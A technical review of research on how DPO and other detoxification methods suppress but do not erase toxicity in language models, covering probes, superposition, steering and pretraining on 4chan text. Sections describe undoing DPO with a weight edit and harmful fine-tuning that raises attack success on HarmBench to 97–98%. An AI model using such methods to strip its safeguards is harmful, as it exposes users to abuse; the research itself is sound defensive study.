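Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, searched for toxicity inside GPT-2 Medium, a model with 24 layers. For each token, every layer adds its results to a running list of 1,024 numbers called the residual stream, and the final state of that list determines the next token. Part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 4,096 neurons. Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and for a residual stream $x$ the MLP adds

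$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(x \cdot k_i).$$

The function $g$ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. A neuron therefore activates when the residual stream matches its key, and adds its value vector to the stream. If that vector points in the same direction as a word's embedding, the word becomes more likely.

To find the toxic neurons, the team trained a linear probe on online comments that people had labelled toxic or not. The probe used the last layer's residual stream, averaged over each comment, and correctly classified 94% of held-out comments. Its weight vector lies in the same space as the value vectors, so the team could rank every value vector by its cosine similarity to the probe. Many of the top 128 promoted a recognisable kind of abuse. One made "idiots", "stupid" and "smug" more likely, and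 another did the same for "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the direction affects what the model writes. They subtracted it from the last layer's residual stream while GPT-2 continued 1,199 of the worst prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.6. This is causal evidence, but it is clearer evidence of control over swearing than of control over abuse in general. Subtracting a fixed vector so close to the output is similar to putting a fixed penalty on each word, and the words nearest to the probe's direction are nearly all obscenities.

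### What DPO did to them

The team next detoxified the model with DPO. For each prompt, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's own and the other was a toxic one that they generated with PPLM. Toxicity fell to 0.208, with perplexity at 23.3. The toxic value vectors hardly changed, which suggests that DPO did not erase them. Every set of parameters in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version.

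The toxic neurons did switch on less, because DPO had shifted the residual stream slightly before it reached them, so that it matched their keys less well. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset and trace it to very small changes in many earlier neurons. Even neurons that are "off" can contribute to it, because $g$ gives them a slightly negative activation instead of exactly zero. Suppose 1,000 such neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and DPO moves each one's value vector by −0.02 along some direction. Each neuron now adds only 0.002 along that direction, but together they add 2. As this explanation requires, the value vectors had mostly moved in the opposite direction to the offset. The team suspects that DPO's penalty for drifting from the original model favours many tiny changes over a few large ones.

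DPO left the toxic neurons intact, so the toxic behaviour should be easy to restore. A small edit to the weights, with no further training, raised toxicity to 0.458, about its level before DPO, without changing perplexity. So DPO's suppression of toxicity in this model was easy to undo.

### How many neurons are involved

Lee also co-authored the main critique, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which examines how much of DPO's effect comes from toxic neurons becoming less active. The team used activation patching, running the original model with chosen neurons fixed at their average post-DPO activations. If those neurons explain DPO's effect, toxicity should fall about as far as it does under DPO.

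| Toxicity score (Detoxify) | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Patching the 256 most toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Patching all neurons that shifted away from toxicity | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium but only 2.5% in Gemma. The rest comes from small shifts across the whole network. In each model, 52% to 58% of neurons changed to add less along the toxicity direction, while the others changed the opposite way and cancelled part of the benefit. The patch in the third row leaves out the neurons that changed the wrong way, which is probably why it beats DPO on two models.

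Yang and colleagues sort the helpful neurons by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO, which gives four groups. They find that DPO also works by promoting "anti-toxic" neurons, which the earlier explanation had left out.

The critique changes the explanation of how DPO suppresses toxicity, but not the conclusion that it does. Both teams found that the weights barely moved. The restoration experiment can't settle their disagreement, because restoring toxicity through a few neurons doesn't show that DPO reduced it through those same neurons. If anything, Yang and colleagues are more pessimistic about whether the suppression will hold. They describe the harmful capabilities as "thinly masked" and suggest that a disturbance almost anywhere in the network could expose them.

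They also simplify by assuming that toxicity lies along one direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2 Medium, the same neuron could be toxic along one and anti-toxic along another, so the neurons no longer divided cleanly into groups.

### Trying to erase toxicity instead

Suppression may be a property of DPO rather than of post-training in general. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, designed a method, REPO, that aims at erasure. Like DPO, it uses a harmless and a toxic continuation of each prompt. A small extra network, the discriminator, looks at the model's activations at each token and guesses which kind of continuation they came from. The language model trains to make those guesses fail, while a second term keeps its predictions on harmless text close to the original model's:

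$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}(\theta,\phi).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the language model's weights and $\phi$ for the discriminator's. Training adjusts the language model to raise the discriminator's error, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$, and the discriminator to lower it, while $\alpha$ balances the two aims. The discriminator sits just before the output, where the activations determine the next-token probabilities. If toxic and harmless continuations produced identical activations there, the model would assign the same next-token probabilities after both.

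The team then briefly fine-tuned the detoxified models on a few toxic examples to see how much toxicity came back. GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 on RealToxicityPrompts before detoxification.

| Method, on GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity after detoxification | After brief toxic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 |

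The model regained about 29% of the lost toxicity after REPO and 46% after DPO. On Gemma-2B, the figures were about 15% and 25%. REPO also resisted hostile prompts much better on GPT-2 Medium. But RMU and circuit breakers act on internal activations too, and the model with circuit breakers ended up more toxic than the original, so acting on activations is evidently not enough to make detoxification last.

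It's also unclear how much REPO erases. A stronger discriminator might detect toxicity that a small one misses. On GPT-2 Small, toxicity was 0.191 with the usual two-layer discriminator and 0.240 with a linear one, so the result depends on what the discriminator can detect. Toxic fine-tuning can also teach a model new abuse as well as uncover old abuse. Separating the two would require giving the same fine-tuning to a model that had never trained on toxic text, but Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues started only from ordinary pretrained models.

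### Models that comply although probes still detect harm

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether training that breaks a model's safety behaviour also destroys its internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They took three models that can write code and fine-tuned each on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Attack success rates on cybersecurity requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, rose from 8–31% to 97–98%.

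They then trained probes at every layer to separate 300 harmful from 300 benign requests, using the activations at the end of each request. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The probes' AUC stayed above 0.97 in the late layers of all three fine-tuned models.

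Tian and colleagues point out that they trained new probes for each fine-tuned model, so their result shows only that some direction still separates harmful from benign requests. That direction may differ from the one the original model used, so the result doesn't establish that these models recognise harm and help anyway. In a further test on five models, fine-tuning rotated the separating direction by 54° on average. A later layer tuned to the old direction would then get a weaker signal, even though a new probe can easily find the new direction.

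Their defence, SafeHold, therefore protects the model's answers and leaves its representations alone. It is for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. The company prepares eight harmful prompts and one standard refusal, and every training step minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. The anchor term penalises any change from the original model's probabilities for the first token of its answer to each of the eight prompts. The refusal term trains the model to produce the whole refusal, because beginning to refuse isn't enough. After harmful fine-tuning, one model gave a refusal opening a probability of at least 0.9 on 32 test requests. On 22 of them, it began to refuse and then produced harmful content.

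Averaged over five models and three benchmarks of harmful coding requests, the attack success rate was 95% without SafeHold and 23% with it. The anchor term alone gave 72%, and the refusal term alone gave 43%. The original models had a rate of 52%, so SafeHold trained them to refuse more than they originally did. The two terms must be weighted carefully. On one model, halving the weight on the refusal term raised the rate from 35% to 70%, and doubling it raised the rate to 59%. The defence also requires control of the training process, so it can't protect a model that anyone can download and fine-tune.

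### What probes cannot show

A high probe score may not mean that a model represents harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that separated harmful from benign prompts with more than 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On harmful prompts from other datasets, accuracy fell below 50% for every model and in some cases nearly to zero. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original datasets.

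The team then replaced the harmful content of the prompts but kept their form, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of these harmless prompts. When the team reworded the same harmless content, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, which shows that the probes had mostly learned the typical form of harmful prompts. Tian and colleagues trained and tested their probes on requests from a single dataset, so their AUC of 0.97 may also partly reflect wording.

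Even when a probe finds the right concept, the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. To test whether the model uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports such a test on a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers broke the model's activations into simpler features, then removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

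*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that activations can also influence a model's answer when probes can barely read the relevant information from them. This was true of some middle-layer activations in image models that count objects. A weak probe result would therefore not prove that detoxification had erased a model's information about toxicity.

### Two opposite conclusions from suppression

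If post-training only suppresses toxicity, keeping toxic text out of pretraining might help by leaving less to suppress. The comparison between REPO and DPO gives this some indirect support, since less toxicity returned after REPO, which aimed to erase it. The support is indirect because erasing toxicity from a trained model is different from never teaching it. All the models in these experiments had already learned from ordinary web text, so the results don't show how quickly a model with clean pretraining would pick up abuse from later fine-tuning.

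Li and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, based partly on the same work by Lee and colleagues. Their case for exposure also requires that more exposure produces a clearer representation, and that a clearer representation gives developers more control. For the first claim, they found that probes were somewhat more accurate on a model trained with 4chan posts, but probe accuracy doesn't establish the second.

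In the models that Tian and colleagues tested, a readable distinction between harmful and benign requests wasn't enough to make a model refuse. This doesn't quite contradict Li and colleagues, who want developers to act on the representation from outside, by steering. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence that steering can work. Using only a toxicity probe, they changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, and toxicity fell at least as far as it did under DPO on all four models. But the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the real text less well than after DPO.

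The same study also suggests that detoxification may not require a very good representation of toxicity. Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with a direction computed from the embeddings of five swear words and five friendly words such as "hello" and "thanks". At a slightly higher setting, this crude direction roughly halved toxicity in all four models, although the probe reduced it more in each. These models had presumably already seen plenty of abusive text in pretraining, so the comparison can't show whether adding more would help.

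The better choice may also depend on who controls the finished model. A company that serves a model through its own website can keep steering on, so it would benefit from a representation that is easy to steer. Once the weights are public, anyone can leave the steering out, so what the model learned in pretraining matters more.

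## Why more toxic examples might make toxicity easier to isolate

Li and colleagues base their case for exposure on a theory of how neural networks store concepts. The argument runs as follows:

1. A network stores each concept as a direction in its activations.
2. A network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of the directions overlap.
3. A concept that is rare in the training data overlaps more with other concepts than a common one does.
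4. Steering along one direction also disturbs every concept whose direction overlaps with it.
5. Toxicity is rare in filtered text, so adding toxic examples should reduce its overlap, and developers could then steer it at a lower cost.

The argument depends most on the claim about rare concepts, and nearly all the direct evidence for that claim comes from networks far smaller than any language model.

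### More concepts than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out the theory in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a property of the input, such as being written in French, a feature. If two features are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the network's activations are $x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the features' directions. This format is convenient because a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover a feature, and each neuron in the next layer computes such a sum.

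A space with $M$ dimensions has room for only $M$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $M$. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The stored features interfere with each other, so reading one also picks up a little of any overlapping feature that is present. Superposition works best when most features are absent from most inputs, since an absent feature can't interfere. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

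Real language models also seem to work this way. They have to represent more than 50,000 tokens, along with many abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found strong superposition in all four families of open models it examined.

### Why a rare concept gets less room

Elhage and colleagues also varied how often one of the five features appeared. When every feature was present in 5% of inputs, their directions formed a regular pentagon. When one feature was more common, the other four directions moved away from its direction, and when it was rarer, they moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network stopped storing it.

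*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference to explain why a network can let rare features overlap. If only one of two overlapping features is present, the network may wrongly register the other. If both are present, their signals add up and the network may misjudge how strong each one is. For independent features that each appear with probability $p$, the first case becomes rarer in proportion to $p$ and the second in proportion to $p^2$. At 5%, one feature appears without the other in 9.5% of inputs, and both appear in only 0.25%. Overlap between rare features therefore causes few errors, and training does little to remove it.

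### Entanglement and the side effects of steering

Li and colleagues measure overlap by a feature's entanglement, its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

Each $v$ is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means a feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it shares a line with at least one of them. The absolute value makes opposite directions count as entangled too, because pushing one feature down pushes its opposite up.

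The side effect of steering follows directly. Suppose that a developer adds a shift of size $s$ along the toxicity direction $v_t$ to the activations $h$. The reading for another feature $j$ becomes

$$v_j \cdot (h + s v_t) = v_j \cdot h + s\,(v_j \cdot v_t).$$

So a shift of 4 moves a feature at cosine 0.8 by 3.2, and one at cosine 0.4 by 1.6. Detoxifying a model uses a negative $s$, which moves the readings by the same amounts in the opposite direction.

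The developer could shift in a slightly different direction that doesn't change one neighbouring feature, but the shift would need to be larger. Moving toxicity by 4 without changing the neighbour takes a shift of 6.7 if the neighbour's cosine with toxicity is 0.8, compared with 4.4 if it is 0.4. The larger shift may disturb other features more. If the other features' directions together span the whole space, any shift will change at least one of them.

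A later layer may also filter out small disturbances. If a neuron responds to a feature only when the feature's reading is above 2, a disturbance of 3.2 can activate it by itself, but one of 1.6 can't. Halving the overlap could therefore more than halve the damage.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports results consistent with side effects that grow with the size of the shift. For every model and steering method in the study, the success rate first rose with steering strength, then fell as more outputs were oversteered. If toxicity overlapped less with other concepts, a developer could perhaps steer harder before the success rate began to fall.

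### The Markov-chain experiment

Li and colleagues tested the claim about rare concepts on a transformer small enough that they could count its features. They generated the data from three Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chains cycled through the same four states but followed different transition rules. Each chain produced four distinct sequences, and the team counted each sequence as a feature, for a total of 12. The transformer had four layers and a residual stream with only four dimensions, so the features had to overlap.

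The team under-sampled one chain by varying amounts and trained ten transformers with different random seeds on each dataset. They then used linear probes to find each feature's direction. When the under-sampled chain supplied little data, its features were more entangled than the other features. As the chain's share of the data grew, the entanglement of its features dropped sharply and approached the other features' average of about 0.8.

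This supports the claim that rarity increases overlap. But more data only lowered the rare features' entanglement to 0.8, which is still high, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that more data would lower it to 0.4. Li and colleagues didn't over-sample a chain, so they didn't test what happens when a feature becomes more common than the rest. They also didn't steer these transformers, so the experiment doesn't show whether lower entanglement reduces the side effects of steering.

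### How much overlap is unavoidable

The Welch bound gives a minimum for the largest entanglement among $N$ features in $M$ dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a short derivation. Put the cosine of every pair of directions in an $N \times N$ table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of this matrix add up to $N$, and because the directions lie in $M$ dimensions, at most $M$ of the eigenvalues are not zero. The squares of $M$ numbers that add up to $N$ must total at least $N^2/M$. The squared eigenvalues have the same total as the squared entries of the table, so subtracting the diagonal leaves

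$$\sum_{i \neq j} (v_i \cdot v_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{N^2}{M} - N = \frac{N(N-M)}{M}.$$

There are $N(N-1)$ entries off the diagonal, and the largest square can't be smaller than the average one. Therefore

$$\max_i \mathcal{E}_i \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}.$$

With 12 features and four dimensions, this is $\sqrt{8/44}$, or about 0.43. It is a minimum for the largest entanglement value and not necessarily for the average, although Li and colleagues also describe it as a minimum for the average.

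The toy transformer couldn't have reached 0.43 exactly because, as Liu, Liu and Gore note, an arrangement can meet the bound only if $N$ is at most $M(M+1)/2$, which is 10 here. But it could have come close. Among the 12 directions that point equally along two of the four axes, such as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0), no two have an absolute cosine above 0.5. So lack of room doesn't explain an average of 0.8.

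The same calculation shows that isolating one concept makes the others overlap more. For the 12 toy features, the squared cosines add up to at least 24. If one feature gets its own dimension, the other 11 share three dimensions, and the minimum rises to about 29.

A language model has many more dimensions. With 1,024 of them, the Welch bound stays below 0.032 no matter how many features there are. Many small overlaps can still add up, but if toxicity overlaps strongly with another concept in a model of that size, a shortage of dimensions is probably not the cause.

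### Overlap that more data may not remove

One likely cause is that the concepts are related. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million Wikipedia passages, and trained small networks to compress and reconstruct these records. Overlap was mainly noise in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where most features were independent, but it can help when features occur together, as real words do. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so a network that gives them similar directions can use one to help reconstruct the other. The networks grouped words by meaning when they had few dimensions, or when the team trained them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in language-model training.

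Abusive posts often name the groups they attack, so training on more of these posts could strengthen the association between toxicity and those groups. That would weaken the case for exposure. Li and colleagues list the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in two of their language models, one trained with 4chan posts and one without. Both lists contain words for minority groups. The list for the model trained with 4chan posts includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jews", "prison" and "helm". Steering the model away from this direction might also make it less likely to mention Jews at all.

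More exposure could also make the toxicity direction easier to find, a benefit that has little to do with entanglement. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found that steering works better for concepts whose positive and negative examples are well separated in the activations. In a synthetic test where the true direction of a feature was known, better separation also went with a more accurate estimate of that direction. This supports the idea that clearly represented concepts are easier to control, but the paper compared different concepts and datasets. Testing the case for exposure requires comparing the same concept in models that saw different amounts of it.

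### How often a fact must appear

The best evidence from real language models on how frequency relates to representation concerns facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 types of factual relation, such as a country and its capital or a musician and their instrument. For each relation, they used eight examples to fit a linear map from the model's representation of the subject to its representation of the answer. They then used the map to edit the subject's representation and change the model's answer, for instance from the trumpet to the guitar as the instrument Miles Davis played. They call the share of successful edits causality, which is closer to a measure of control than probe accuracy is. They counted a relation as almost perfectly linear if its causality was above 0.9.

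The team also counted how often each subject appeared near its answer in the training data. Relations consistently became linear once their pairs had appeared together, on average, at least this many times:

| Model | Co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

The correlation between co-occurrence and causality was 0.82 in the OLMo models. It didn't matter when in pretraining the examples appeared, because a relation that passed the threshold early was already likely to be linear. Some relations became linear with fewer examples than the threshold. A model can also answer correctly without a good linear map for the relation. For example, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars given a few examples in the prompt, but causality was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times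 on average.

Merullo and colleagues counted examples in existing corpora without adding or removing any, so common relations may differ from rare ones in ways besides frequency. They also measured whether a linear representation exists, not how much it overlaps with others. They left non-factual concepts for future work.

If toxicity behaved like one of these facts, adding more would bring little benefit, because ordinary web text would already contain enough. Even GPT-2's corpus had about 340,000 toxic documents, far more than a few thousand. But the thresholds are averages over specific pairs, and toxicity has many specific forms. A filtered corpus might contain plenty of common insults but very few examples of a coded slur against a small group. This seems the most plausible argument for exposure, and it would favour adding examples of the missing kinds of abuse over adding a large amount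 of unselected forum text.

### Toxicity as a single direction

The argument so far treats toxicity as one feature, but threats, obscenities and polite stereotypes have little in common on the surface. *IDEEA* (2026), a steering method, is based on the observation that a concept's activations usually fall in several separate regions. A single average direction may then be wrong for many inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering moved 29% to 43% of test examples opposite to the intended direction. Steering worked best when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed roughly the same way. Adding more varied abuse to the training data could make those differences less consistent, even if the model learned each kind of abuse better.

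The theory also doesn't predict a best amount of toxic text. In the pentagon experiment, a feature kept gaining room as it became more common, which suggests that more toxic text should keep making toxicity easier to steer. But Li and colleagues' language models were least toxic after steering when 4chan posts made up 10% of the training data, and larger shares made them more toxic again. One possible reason is that exposure also raises a model's default toxicity, so steering has more to remove. Li and colleagues leave the exact relationship between frequency and steerability open.

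## Adding raw toxic text to pretraining

To test the case for exposure on real language models, Li and colleagues pretrained models with the same architecture on different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then applied the same detoxification methods to each model. The models trained on some 4chan text started out more toxic than those trained on none, but usually ended up less toxic. The size of the final difference depends on the test, the detoxification method and the drawbacks one is willing to accept.

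### Six mixtures of clean and toxic text

Li and colleagues used the architecture of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They took clean text from C4, a collection of web pages already filtered to remove low-quality and toxic material, and toxic text from a published archive of posts to 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. They treat C4 as almost completely clean and 4chan as almost completely toxic. The second assumption is somewhat too strong, because people on any forum also write harmless posts. The percentages below are therefore shares of 4chan text, and only roughly shares of toxic text.

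Every model trained on the same amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens. The team raised the share of 4chan posts in the mixture from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which brought the total to 25.7 billion tokens at 25%. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds. They don't recommend using 25%, and tested it only to be sure of passing the best amount.

Keeping the amount of C4 text constant means that any harm can't be due to the model seeing less clean text. But models with more 4chan text also trained for longer. At 10% 4chan text, the extra text is about 2.2 billion tokens, or 11% more training than the clean model had.

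### The models before detoxification

General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. Li and colleagues compared models trained on the same number of tokens, so longer training doesn't explain the differences. But guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so all of these models had learned little of what it tests. Average accuracy on eight other tests was 51% or 52% for every mixture. The largest change was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the clean model scored 58% and the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 50%.

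Exposure made the models better at recognising toxicity. The team showed each model four worked examples and then asked whether a statement from ToxiGen was toxic. The answers became more accurate as the share of 4chan text rose. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) had similarly found, in *A Pretrainer’s Guide to Training Data*, that filtering toxic text out of pretraining weakens this ability.

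Exposure also made the models more toxic by default. Li and colleagues had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations from 0 to 100 with the Perspective API. With 10% 4chan text, the score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. They don't say how many continuations they sampled per prompt or how they combined the scores, so these figures are only comparable with each other. The figures do show that, of these models, a developer who planned no further intervention would want the one trained without 4chan text.

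Li and colleagues next looked for a clearer representation of toxicity in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. For each of the 384 attention heads, they trained a linear probe to separate toxic from benign ToxiGen statements, using 8,960 statements and holding out a fifth of them for testing. Average accuracy was slightly higher in the model trained on 4chan text, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points for the difference. That model also had more heads with especially high accuracy. Li and colleagues put more weight on this second result because ITI, their steering method, only acts on the most accurate heads.

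The interval is narrow partly because it treats the heads as separate observations. Heads in the same model share their training, so the result shows that these particular models differ but is much weaker evidence that another pair would. Another problem is that the probe comparison used the model with 25% 4chan text, while steering worked best on the one with 10%. If probe accuracy keeps rising between 10% and 25% while steering gets worse, probe accuracy isn't what makes a model easy to steer. Li and colleagues don't report probe results for the mixtures in between, so there is no way to tell.

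They also counted toxic words among the 50 tokens nearest to each model's toxicity direction, and found about six for the clean model and eleven for the model trained with 25% 4chan text. The count depends heavily on which words are judged toxic. The clean model's list already includes "hate", "fool" and a slur for Japanese people, and the other list probably reaches eleven only if words such as "worse" or "dying" are counted.

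### Steering at equal cost

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues applied ITI to 30 heads in each model at three strengths: 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong). The table shows results for the clean model and the model with 10% 4chan text (the "exposed model"). Loss is cross-entropy on OpenWebText.

| Steering | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | Exposed: ToxiGen | Exposed: RealToxicityPrompts | Exposed: loss |
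|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

In every row with steering, the exposed model is less toxic than the clean model. With strong steering it scores 2.6 on ToxiGen, compared with 19.8 for the clean model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the model with 10% 4chan text was the least toxic while keeping strong language abilities. But the lowest scores come with a loss of 3.23, which means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 25, compared with about 1 in 14 without steering.

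The same strength evidently has a larger effect on the exposed model, both good and bad. One likely reason is that ITI multiplies the strength by how much a head's output normally varies along the chosen direction. If exposure makes the activations vary more along the toxicity direction, a strength of 12 shifts them further in the exposed model. It is therefore better to compare the models at settings with a similar loss than to compare them within a row of the table.

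The clean model with strong steering and the exposed model with medium steering both have a loss of about 2.86. The exposed model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 compared with 13.3).

The exposed model does better on both toxicity tests, with a lower loss. With weak steering, it has a loss of 2.65 and scores 16.3 on ToxiGen and 20.1 on RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better). The clean model needs medium steering, at a loss of 2.72, to get a similar 20.4 on RealToxicityPrompts, and it still scores 28.3 on ToxiGen.

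Few of the settings match exactly, but one can estimate the missing values by drawing a straight line between neighbouring ones. For example, a loss of 2.65 is two-ninths of the way from the clean model's weak setting to its medium setting, so its estimated ToxiGen score there is

$$36.3 - \tfrac{2}{9}\,(36.3 - 28.3) \approx 34.5.$$

| Loss | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: exposed | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: exposed |
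|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 (estimate) | 16.3 | 23.8 (estimate) | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4 (estimate) | 20.4 | 18.1 (estimate) |
| 2.85 | 21.4 (estimate) | 8.2 | 14.7 (estimate) | 14.3 |
| 2.88 | 19.8 | 7.8 (estimate) | 13.3 | 13.7 (estimate) |

On ToxiGen, the exposed model's score is at most half the clean model's at every loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, its advantage shrinks from almost four points to zero as the loss increases. Differences of a point or less probably mean little with two training runs per mixture.

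The exposed model's loss starts 0.02 higher, so one could also compare the rise in loss instead of its level. Weak steering raises the loss of both models by 0.03. It lowers the clean model's toxicity score from 41.4 to 36.3 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 24.8 on RealToxicityPrompts. The exposed model's score falls from 49.5 to 16.3 on ToxiGen and from 46.1 to 20.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. This is the best evidence for exposure in the steering experiment, because the exposed model starts out more toxic than the clean model and still ends up less toxic on both tests.

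The exposed model with weak steering beats the four methods that involve different training: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and MEDA and INST, which label the toxicity of the pretraining text. Li and colleagues go further and write that it beats all the baselines at the lowest loss, but the clean model with strong steering scores lower on RealToxicityPrompts, and the clean model with weak steering has a slightly lower loss.

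### Why the two tests disagree

Part of the reason may be where the steering directions come from. Li and colleagues trained their head probes on ToxiGen and probably took the steering directions from those probes. If so, the ToxiGen prompts resemble the text the directions came from. RealToxicityPrompts is the better test of whether the directions work on other text. Li and colleagues also don't say whether they kept the 3,000 test prompts separate from the 8,960 statements they used for probing. Any overlap would make both models' ToxiGen scores look better than they should, so it can't explain the whole gap between the models.

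Steering may also lower the ToxiGen score partly by making the model change the subject. Every ToxiGen statement is about a minority group, and the Perspective API tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions such groups. Words for these groups are close to the toxicity direction in both the clean model and the model with 25% 4chan text, and the same may be true of the exposed model. RealToxicityPrompts covers ordinary web text, where changing the subject would help less. Counting how often the steered continuations still mention the group in the prompt would test this explanation, but Li and colleagues don't report such a count.

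### Prompting, fine-tuning and DPO

The simplest intervention was an instruction to be respectful, avoid stereotypes and produce no toxic content. With this instruction, the clean model scored 32.1 on ToxiGen and 31.0 on RealToxicityPrompts, where the instruction had almost no effect. The exposed model scored 29.1 and 24.8. Its advantage is modest, but both models had the same loss (2.62), and the method doesn't use a probe, so concerns about a direction learned from ToxiGen don't apply.

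Li and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and DPO on models with up to 20% 4chan text.

| 4chan share | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | Fine-tuning: loss | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 2.69 | 33.9 | 19.9 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
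| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 2.73 | 26.9 | 13.2 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 2.75 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 2.75 |

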